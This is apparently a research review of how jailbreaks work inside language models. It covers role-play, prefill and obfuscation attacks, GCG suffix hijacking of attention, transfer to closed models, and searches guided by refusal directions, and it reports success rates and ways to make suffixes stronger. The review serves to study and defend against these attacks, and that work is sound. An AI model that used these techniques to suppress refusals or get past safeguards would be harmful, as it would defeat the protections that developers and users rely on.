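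The signal still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the smallest model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe's score predicted which requests the model would refuse somewhat better than chance (0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance).

Kwon then added the harmfulness direction back at different points in that model's reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusal for 42% of the requests, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal for only 6%, even at double strength. The third explanation depends on something like this being true, with the same signal having much more effect early in a reply than late. However, the signal was artificial and the model was very small, so the result is weaker evidence about when refusal signals arise naturally.

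After a forced opening, the model seems to keep answering mostly because language models tend to continue text in the way it began. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other tokens left them at about 1%. Kwon also tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training and so has little trained refusal for an attack to disable. There, the same cut reduced harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

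Kwon's results also weaken the case that models recognise harm while writing it. Readings from the start of a reply depended on the words placed there. A forced opening about something harmless lowered the harmfulness reading further than the attack did, even though the request was just as harmful. The signals in *HARC*'s replies could likewise reflect the harmful text the model had just written.

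### Where role-play loses the signal

If persona attacks suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, something must weaken between the request and the reply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for where this happens. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests wrapped in four role-play scenarios. Refusal rates started between 41% and 99%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to at most about 10% when averaged over the scenarios.

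The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the two groups' average activations is $\mathbf{r}$ without role-play and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with it. They measured how much of the original difference survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

In two dimensions, suppose the difference between harmful and harmless requests is (3, 0) without role-play. If role-play changes it to (2.4, 1), the score is 7.2/9, or 0.8, and most of the original difference remains. If role-play changes it to (0.3, 1), the score is 0.1. Harmful and harmless requests still differ, but hardly any of the difference lies in the original direction.

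On one benchmark, three of the models had enough successful and failed attacks to compare. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the late-layer scores were 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the reply. When the model still refused, the score at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the weakening therefore happens even when the attack fails, and the further loss when it succeeds is fairly small.

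For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a standard system message and the role-play prompts didn't, which could have contributed to the difference in results. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the activations at the markers. Restoring the lost difference brought refusals back to 100% in the best cases, and removing it from plain requests stopped up to 97% of refusals. They treat these results as exploratory because they built and tested the edits on the same requests. In a stricter test on Llama, they fixed their choices in advance and replaced the outputs of a small group of attention heads with those from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of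 heads had no comparable effect.

The edits were less selective than these figures suggest. One that countered the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of the harmless requests, by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything shows that the activations influence refusal, but it doesn't isolate how role-play changed this particular judgement. Some parts of a role-play prompt also had little effect alone but a large effect in combination, so adding up their separate effects would misstate the effect of the whole prompt.

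### What makes an explanation good?

None of the three explanations covers all these attacks. Code obfuscation looks most like the model failing to detect harm, role-play looks like the model detecting harm but not refusing, and prefill shows that a signal can come too late to matter. How confident we can be in any of this depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

To show that a signal inside the model helps cause a jailbreak's success, researchers have to change the signal and see whether refusal returns. The measurements of attacks in *JailbreakLens* and *HARC* don't include this test, so they describe successful attacks but don't establish why they succeed.

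Interventions can also mislead without a control. Kwon overwrote the activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from harmful requests, and refusals returned in 100% of cases. Overwriting it with the average from harmless requests had the same effect, so the first result doesn't show that a missing harmfulness signal caused the compliance. Any large enough disturbance seems to have stopped the forced opening from working. Kwon got better evidence by adding only the harmfulness direction, which restored refusals in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

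A good explanation should also hold for cases that played no part in finding it. New requests are an easier test of this than new attacks. Kwon used one set of requests to compute the overall difference between a refusing and a complying state. Adding that difference restored refusal for 74% of a separate set, while a random control restored it for none, but the attack was the same in both sets. In Chowdhury and colleagues' final test, 230 of the 258 reserved requests had already appeared in earlier analyses, so most of them weren't new.

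New kinds of attack are a harder test. Ball and colleagues come closest to passing it, since a vector from one kind of jailbreak stopped others, but it is unclear what that vector represents. They proposed a drop in harmfulness as the explanation, which has only correlational support.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If attacks work in different ways, a general explanation may be the wrong aim. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead ask why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular request. Their method, LOCA, compares the plain request, which the model refuses, with the jailbreak version, which it answers. It then looks for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak version that bring the refusal back. Each change sets one sparse autoencoder feature, at one token, to its value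 in the plain request.

Trying every combination would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each change:

$$d(i,\mathbf{v}) = \big(\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}_{\text{plain}}\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{jail}})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\,\big((\mathbf{h}'_i-\mathbf{h}_i)\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation of token $i$ in the jailbreak, $\mathbf{h}'_i$ is its counterpart in the plain request, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's direction. KL measures the difference between the model's predictions for the first word of the reply in the two cases. The first factor estimates how quickly that difference changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction, and the second is the size of the move. LOCA makes the change that should reduce the difference most, then recalculates and repeats.

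In Llama 3.1 8B, 6 to 8 changes were enough on average. The averages for three Gemma and Qwen models were between 9 and 12. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja had adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 changes.

In one example, two changes restored Llama's refusal of a persona-type jailbreak asking how to get firearms illegally. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had hidden the harm and made the request resemble harmless programming work. When they repeated the analysis at an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five changes. These involved features for website notices and chemical companies, and the last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, though the researchers say they probably misread that feature. The same jailbreak can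 evidently have more than one minimal explanation, and the easiest one to understand isn't necessarily the most accurate.

LOCA does well on causal intervention, because each of its explanations consists of changes that altered the model's output. But it counts a refusal as restored when the reply starts with the same word as the original refusal. In 10% of the eligible Llama cases, the successful jailbreak's reply already started with that word, often "I". Kumar and Ahuja also had a classifier judge full replies to 50 jailbreaks, and LOCA again beat the other methods. They ran that check after all 20 changes, so it doesn't confirm that six are enough to stop a harmful answer.

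The controls raise a bigger doubt about LOCA's explanations. A jailbreak prompt is usually longer than the plain request, so LOCA has to match tokens between the two. Matching the request's tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order or by similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry the same safety information, so it would not matter which ones are matched. The result could also mean that the replacement values matter less than the explanations imply. Taking the values from a harmless request, as Kwon did, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

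LOCA's results also don't show whether its explanations hold for unseen attacks. The jailbreaks came from a collection of 35 methods, but LOCA fits a new explanation to each jailbreak and tests it on that same prompt. If the firearms explanation is right, the same two changes should restore refusal when someone uses that jailbreak to ask for something else.

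## How do adversarial suffixes redirect a model's attention?

A GCG suffix leaves the request unchanged. If an attacker appends one to a question about yoga, the word "yoga" keeps the same activations, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The suffix can affect only its own tokens, the closing markers of the chat template and the reply. This makes suffixes easier to trace than persona attacks, which put text before the request, or code obfuscation, which rewrites it.

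Anything the closing markers carry about yoga has to reach them through attention. At each marker, an attention head gives a weight to every token up to that point, and the weights add up to one. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\mathbf{u}_j$ is what the head would copy from token $j$, the head's output is

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

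Suppose that in the yoga-refusing model, "yoga" has 10 units along the refusal direction and every other token has none. With an attention weight of 0.6 on "yoga", the marker receives 6 units. If the suffix draws so much attention that the weight on "yoga" falls to 0.1, the marker receives 1 unit, which may be too little to produce a refusal.

### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with one adversarial suffix that worked on the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, because any added text takes some attention away from the request.

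The refusal direction, measured at the last token before the reply, was strong when the request stood alone and stayed strong with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for harmless requests.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. Random suffixes didn't have this effect, so the extra length doesn't explain the change.

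This experiment is clean but very small. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one model and one suffix and isn't a full explanation. They note in their acknowledgements that a team member had identified the suffix as universal for the model, meaning that it worked on many requests. Much of GCG's output works on few requests, so this suffix may be unrepresentative. They also only observed the attention heads and didn't move the attention back to the request to see whether refusals returned, so the shift could have accompanied the loss of refusal without causing it.

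### About 1,200 suffixes

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the same effect with about 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful instructions. With that many suffixes, they could investigate why some work on many instructions and others on hardly any, even though the same kind of search produced them all.

The researchers first tested whether a suffix acts directly on the closing markers or later, on the tokens of the reply as the model writes them. They blocked the flow of information along particular routes to see whether the attack still worked, and restored it to see whether success came back. Both tests pointed to the route from the suffix to the closing markers. The researchers call the mechanism shallow because it operates at the last few tokens before the reply begins.

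These tests supply the intervention missing from the Qwen experiment. If the attack fails when the suffix can't reach the markers, the attack depends on that connection. Some suffixes may use the connection more than others, so the next step was to measure how much each one uses it.

### The dominance score

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence. Suppose 90% of a marker's attention goes to a suffix whose tokens carry vectors of length 0.1, and 10% goes to a request whose tokens carry vectors of length 4. The suffix then contributes 0.09 to the output and the request contributes 0.4, so the request has more influence even though it gets less attention.

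The dominance score instead measures how much of what attention writes into the closing markers comes from the suffix, counting only the part that points the same way as the total. For example, suppose attention writes a total of (4, 0) into a marker, with (3, 1) coming from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The second numbers cancel out, and the suffix supplies 3 of the remaining 4 units, so it dominates this marker with three quarters of the output. If the contributions were swapped, most of the output would come from the request, and a refusal would be more likely.

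GCG suffixes were unusually dominant, an effect that Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.55, which is substantial for a measure that doesn't capture what the suffix contains. Still, dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55 squared). How far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction may explain some of the rest, and it helps to predict transfer.

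### Does the suffix dilute the refusal signal or oppose it?

A high dominance score could reflect either of two mechanisms. In the yoga example, the signal fell from 6 units to 1 because the suffix took attention away from "yoga". It would also fall to 1 if the attention on "yoga" stayed the same and the suffix added −5 along the refusal direction. Blocking the suffix may not distinguish these mechanisms, because a block that returns the suffix's share of attention to the other tokens would undo both effects.

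The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues observed is consistent with dilution. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* provides some evidence for opposition as well. Attention sinks are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify, such as punctuation and the marker that begins the text. Tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks, and the paper reports that they disturb the residual stream along the refusal direction, so that the stream becomes less and less aligned with refusal in later layers.

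The same study changed the sinks' influence directly. Strengthening it raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so an attack that worked on 10% of requests would reach about 38% with the largest increase, and one that worked on 50% would drop to 8% with the largest cut. Because success rose and fell with the sinks' influence, the result is good evidence that suffix sinks help cause the jailbreak. It doesn't rule out dilution, since a token that attracts a lot of attention leaves less for the request.

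*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared a model's activations with and without GCG suffixes, the gibberish strings added to a request, using a dictionary of directions that stand for named concepts. Before the model had written anything, the suffixes had moved its activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a proxy objective. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a plausible way for a model to represent nonsense attached to an instruction. But the study picked out the concepts that shifted most, and some concept would rank first for any suffix. The labels are suggestive, but they would be more convincing if changing the activations along those directions also changed whether the model refused.

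*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) searched for the circuit behind successful suffix attacks, meaning the small part of the model's computation that matters most for them. The most important components attended to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the request and the suffix all at once. The paper interprets this as support for an older hypothesis that jailbreaks make a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. This seems to conflict with the idea that the suffix draws attention away from the request, but both can be true, because a component can attend to all three parts while most of what it passes on comes from one. Attention maps don't show how much each part contributes, which is why researchers also measure contributions.

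### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Most of this evidence concerns suffixes. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, argue that a loss of attention to the harmful request is universal across jailbreaks. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. For each head, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the request, and divided the total during the attack by the total for the request alone:

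$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{during attack}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

If a head gives 50% of its attention to the request when there is no attack text, and 15% once the attack text is added, its rate is 0.3 (15% divided by 50%). In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the GCG search. Since the search starts with an unoptimised suffix already in place, this fall reflects the search's changes to the suffix and not just the presence of extra text. The other three models showed the same pattern.

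The evidence for other attacks is weaker. Hu and colleagues also examined AutoDAN's readable prompts and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. They replaced random portions of each attack with the letter "x", then reduced the number of replacements in stages. With fewer replacements, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. But real sentences probably draw more attention than a row of x's whether or not they are a jailbreak. Restoring an equally long passage about gardening might lower attention to the request just as much, yet the model might still refuse. Without that comparison, the result shows that attention falls when these attacks succeed, but not that the fall causes their success.

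The measure also averages over every head in the model, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal. The eight heads in the Qwen experiment were chosen because they contribute to refusal.

Poetry is harder to reconcile with the claim of universality. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful prompts in prose and the same prompts rewritten as poems. The attack success rate was 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for poems. The researchers then separately totalled the model's attention to harmful content, figurative language, punctuation and other categories while it wrote the first 50 tokens of each reply.

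Classifiers trained on these attention summaries distinguished poems from prose almost perfectly. They were much worse, though still better than chance, at identifying which poems had worked as jailbreaks. If jailbreaks in general worked by drawing attention away from harmful content, the successful poems should have been easier to identify.

One likely reason is that a poem changes the request itself. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that rewriting a request as a poem tends to replace explicit harmful words with metaphors, and that putting those words back changed whether the poems worked. A suffix leaves the harmful words in the prompt, so it has to reduce what the markers receive from them, whereas a poem may contain few of those words.

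The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Sorokoletova and colleagues measured attention during the reply, after the effect that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe had happened. They also kept only the strongest weight from any head, which could hide a change in the few heads that matter for refusal. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how much attention weights explain. They cite 2019 work by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention does help explain predictions if the alternative patterns must be realistic. The blocking tests on suffixes avoid much of this dispute because they change the flow of information and measure the effect on the output.

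### Stronger suffixes

Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for the hijacking effect to GCG's usual score, so that the search favoured suffixes with more influence over the closing markers. Average universality, the share of harmful requests on which a typical suffix works, rose in all three model families they tried:

| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the added reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
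| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 20.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% | 1.1 |

The improvement varies more between models when measured as a ratio than in percentage points. Llama has the largest ratio, but the average suffix against it still fails on nine requests out of ten. Qwen was already easy to attack, and the reward added only 3.5 percentage points. Gemma had the largest absolute gain, just under 10 points.

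The correlation of 0.55 between universality and dominance is probably at least partly causal. If more universal suffixes were more dominant only for some unrelated reason, rewarding dominance would not have helped the search, but it did. The size of the causal share is hard to quantify because a changed score can also help a search in incidental ways, for example by steering it away from suffixes that suit only one request.

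An attacker can generate fifty suffixes, test them all and keep the best, so the best suffix matters more than the average one. A higher average doesn't show whether the reward also improved the best suffixes or mainly turned bad ones into mediocre ones, which would help the attacker little.

### Weakening the effect

As a defence, Ben-Tov and colleagues damped the hijacking effect inside the model while it processed the prompt, which cut attack success from about 60% to between 9% and 24%. The model became slightly less useful on ordinary tasks. Some loss is to be expected, because real prompts don't mark where a suffix begins, and harmless prompts can also contain a few tokens that strongly influence the reply, such as "answer in French" at the end of a question.

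Hu and colleagues tried a broader remedy, sharpening the model's attention so that it concentrates on fewer tokens of the prompt. They tested it on a mixture of GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot and other jailbreaks that had all worked before. On average 51% still worked, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 to 75% on Mistral. The models' win rate against an older OpenAI model, a rough measure of answer quality, fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. An earlier defence by the same three researchers, which weakens suspicious input tokens and doesn't target attention directly, did about as well (48% and 82.9%), but sharpening used fewer computing resources.

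It is also uncertain whether sharpening works by returning attention to the request. Hu and colleagues point out that it could instead concentrate attention on the attack text, in which case the attack would fail because the model no longer attends enough to the harmful request to act on it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' results don't show whether their finding helps defenders more than attackers. The added reward raised attack success rates by at most 10 points and damping lowered them by at least 36, but these figures come from different test sets. The attack figures average over suffixes of every quality, and none exceeds 39% even with the reward, whereas the defence was tested on attacks that succeeded about 60% of the time without it. Those suffixes were also made without knowledge of the defence, and an attacker who knows about the damping can search for suffixes that work in spite of it.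 It is unclear whether damping would stop suffixes optimised for dominance more easily than ordinary ones. They rely more heavily on the flow that damping weakens, but they could be so dominant that enough of their influence survives.

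## Why do some suffixes work on other requests and other models?

Research on the internals of open models could endanger closed ones mainly through transfer, which is when a text found using an open model also works on a closed one. In 2023, GCG suffixes made on open models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

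A suffix can transfer to other requests or to other models. A suffix found for the yoga question might get the same model to answer other yoga questions, or get a different model that also refuses yoga questions to answer the original one. Only transfer between models threatens closed chatbots, but transfer between requests is easier to study.

### Why text can transfer when internal changes don't

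Suppose two models give identical replies to every prompt, but one represents refusal in the first number of its activations and the other in the second. Subtracting 3 from the first number may stop refusals in the first model, but it won't affect refusals in the second. But any text that stops refusals in the first model also stops them in the second, because their replies are identical.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. If the second model's activations are a random rotation of the first's, the most efficient internal change for the first model has an effect on the second whose average size, as a share of the original effect, is about

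$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of numbers in an activation. With 4,096 numbers, the share is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it.

Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also tested eight open language models. They optimised continuous vectors that feed into a model in place of ordinary tokens. The vectors jailbroke the models they were made for but mostly failed on others, except where the two models' representations were closely aligned.

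A researcher with access to the internals of two models can sometimes map a refusal direction from one to the other. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports doing this from Mamba, which doesn't use attention, to Mistral, which does. Removing the mapped direction gave an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 27% for a random control. This is evidence that different architectures represent refusal in related ways, but someone attacking a closed model still needs text that transfers.

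### Three measures of what a suffix does

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They did this separately on Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Trying each suffix on the other 99 requests gave 990,000 observations per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

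The researchers used three geometric measures to explain the successes. Refusal connectivity is how far a request's activation lies along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation sideways. In two dimensions, with the refusal direction pointing along the first axis, a request with a refusal connectivity of 4 might respond to three suffixes like this:

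| Prompt | Activation | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (4, 1) | | |
| With suffix A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| With suffix B | (4, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| With suffix C | (1, 5) | 3 | 4 |

Suffix B changes the activation more than A does but leaves the refusal signal at full strength. If only that signal matters, A and C should work equally well and B should fail.

### What predicts success on other requests

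Suffix push was the strongest predictor overall. With all three measures in the same statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in the other three models. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak in every model except Llama 3.2, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. In Vicuna, connectivity was a stronger predictor than push.

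The results for orthogonal shift were less consistent. Considered alone, more sideways movement was associated with more success in all four models. Once the analysis accounted for push and connectivity, the relationship became weak in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and reversed in Vicuna and Llama 2. One likely reason is that suffixes with a strong push also tend to move activations sideways, so orthogonal shift was partly a proxy for push.

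Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer success in every model, and almost none in Vicuna. A suffix found for one fraud request is therefore only slightly more likely to work on another fraud request than on a request about something else.

These correlations are less useful for prediction than they look, because measuring push requires running the model on the request with the suffix, and a researcher could just as easily let it finish and read the reply. Researchers also measure push just before the reply begins, when the refusal direction already tracks whether the model will refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that more universal suffixes capture more of the model's attention. This may be an earlier stage of the same process, since taking attention from the request is one way to weaken the refusal signal.

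### From one model to another

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, push and connectivity predicted success much as they had within Qwen, and the measures together explained about 35% of the variation. For transfer from Qwen to Llama, the measures explained 4%, and none of the effects was statistically significant. Successes were too rare in that direction for the analysis to show that push doesn't matter.

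One pair of small models is weak evidence for a general asymmetry, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a public competition in prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads). The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. This could be a selection effect, because only a strong attack can beat a robust model. If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, closed models are partly protected by being more robust than the open models on which attackers have to practise.

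Jailbreaks may also transfer better between similar models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models and compared how each pair of models represented harmless prompts. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another when the two had similar representations. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Training one model to imitate another's replies to harmless prompts made their representations more similar and increased transfer. But imitation also changes other things, such as the style of the replies, so similarity may not be the only cause.

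For GCG suffixes, however, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity between models on harmful prompts predicted transfer very well within a model family (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes transferred slightly less often between more similar models. The two studies used different attacks and different measures of similarity, which could explain the disagreement. An attacker targeting a closed model usually has to work from a model in another family, where similarity predicts transfer less reliably.

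Suffixes don't always transfer, even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix searches, reports that suffixes made on a base model stopped working altogether on copies adapted with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

### Using the correlations to make stronger suffixes

If push causes success, a search that rewards push should find better suffixes. Ball and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2, using 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix. They added a reward for push to GCG's score, and in a smaller test a reward for orthogonal shift. Each success rate is an average over all the suffixes from a search, tried on all 20 requests:

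| Reward added | Ordinary GCG | Best result with the reward | Result with the strongest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 1.38% | 2.14% | 1.01% |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.45% | 2.65% | 0.10% |

The best results are relative gains of 55% and 83%, but even these suffixes failed about 97% of the time or more. Ball and colleagues also tried six strengths of each reward on the same requests and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The orthogonal-shift result is especially uncertain. Successes rose from 29 to 53, but one good suffix can account for up to 20 of them, so two lucky suffixes could explain the difference.

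Rewording the requests had an even smaller effect. Versions that lay further along the refusal direction were somewhat harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, which correspond to about 1% and 3% of the variation in jailbreak success.

The strong correlations may have led to such modest gains for several reasons. A search rewarded too heavily for push may make less progress on the other part of its score, getting the model to begin a harmful answer. It may also find suffixes that lower the measured signal without lowering whatever else supports refusal, such as the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The choice of model probably matters too. The three measures explained only 19% of the variation in Llama 3.2, compared with 50–69% in the other models, so a test on Qwen or Llama 2 might have shown a larger gain.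 None of these experiments tested whether the altered suffixes transferred to another model.

### Stronger transfer from suppressing refusal

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, did test transfer between models, with much larger gains. They added a penalty for the refusal direction to two existing searches, GCG and AutoDAN, and ran them on Llama 3 8B. They then tried a single suffix from each search on 50 new harmful requests to OpenAI's models:

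| Target | GCG | GCG with refusal penalty | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |

The penalty helped in every row. Huang and colleagues also changed the reply that the search aims for, but this seems to explain little of the improvement. On Llama 3 itself, ordinary GCG succeeded 2% of the time. Adding the penalty alone raised this to 50%, and making both changes raised it to 58%.

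However, much of the transfer doesn't depend on the refusal direction. AutoDAN, which starts from a prompt that a person wrote, already worked on more than half the requests to GPT-4o without the penalty. Choosing the best of 50 suffixes also made a large difference. When ordinary GCG suffixes were transferred to one Mistral model, the success rate was 22% if each suffix was used only on the request it was made for, and 82% if the best suffix was used on every request.

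SCAV, an earlier attack that also uses internal safety signals, had a 54% success rate on GPT-4, compared with 52% for the new method. When the attacker could try 50 suffixes per request, SCAV reached 92% on GPT-4o, compared with 86% for AutoDAN with the penalty and 70% without it. On a specially hardened Mistral model, the penalty reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%.

Huang and colleagues report the success of a selected suffix, while Ball and colleagues average over every suffix their search produced, and an average can hide a few suffixes that work often. The teams also used different models and judges. Their results are therefore compatible, but only Huang and colleagues provide evidence that suppressing the refusal direction in an open model can help an attacker against a closed one.

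### Models from 2026

The newest closed model in that study was OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, on which one suffix succeeded 66% of the time. No published study appears to have tested suffixes optimised against a refusal direction on a closed model released in 2026. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) includes the recent Qwen 3.6 27B in its tests of prompts guided by probes, but it examines transfer only between open models, with mixed results compared with an unguided search.

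The closest test on newer closed models is in Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). It used suffixes made on Vicuna and Llama 2 by a search that penalises the wording of refusals and doesn't use internal signals. Of 200 harmful requests, the suffixes succeeded on 2% with GPT-5.4 mini and 28.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both with reasoning turned off. The published results don't include a success rate for the requests without suffixes, so some of Gemini's 28.5% may be requests it would have answered anyway. Both models were more vulnerable to a hand-written template combined with a suffix, which succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

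Ordinary GCG suffixes have also transferred poorly to recent closed models in prompt injection attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes made on a small Qwen model succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other kinds of text still transfer between models. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreak prompts developed on Qwen 2.5 14B transferred at average rates of 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% to GPT-5.1 and 47.5% to Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. The paper cautions that these rates don't establish that shared weaknesses in refusal caused the transfer.

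Failed transfers are just as hard to interpret. Luo and Han left the most advanced closed models out of their main tests because attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. They attribute this to the companies' extensive safety mechanisms. If a filter blocks a gibberish suffix before the model reads it, researchers can't tell from the failure whether the suffix would have weakened the model's refusal signal.

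## Do attacks guided by internal signals beat attacks that ignore them?

Attacks guided by internal signals have beaten unguided ones by wide margins in some experiments and not at all in others. Even when a guided attack succeeds, the signal may not be the reason. In one experiment, researchers reversed the signal and the attack worked about as well as before.

### What an internal signal can replace

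An internal signal can replace the goal that an automated search's score rewards, or it can reduce the compute needed to calculate the score.

GCG and AutoDAN normally reward prompts that produce an agreeable opening, which is only a rough sign of a successful reply. With the yoga-refusing model, a prompt that would get the reply "Yoga can improve your balance" might score badly because the reply doesn't begin with "Sure". An attacker who can read the refusal direction, or has a probe for harmfulness, can instead reward prompts that lower either reading.

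Computation matters because the search has to run each candidate prompt through the whole model to find out how likely the agreeable opening is. A probe can read the model's internal state partway through, so the search can skip the remaining layers. With a probe halfway up the model, scoring a prompt takes roughly half the computation, but this helps only if the probe's reading predicts what the model will eventually do.

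### A new goal for the search

*Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCAV, an attack that keeps AutoDAN's search method but changes its goal. SCAV searches for prompts that lower a probe's estimate that the request is harmful, while changing the model's activation as little as possible. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ordinary AutoDAN got relevant answers from Llama 2 7B 22% of the time, compared with 60% for SCAV. On the 13B version, the rate rose from 18% to 46%. Since the two attacks search in the same way, the new goal probably explains most of the gain. However, more than half of the replies had flaws such as repetition.

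SCAV's advantage over AutoDAN almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues ran both attacks on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. SCAV succeeded on 4% of requests and AutoDAN on 2%. Huang and colleagues also used a different judge, which may account for some of the change.

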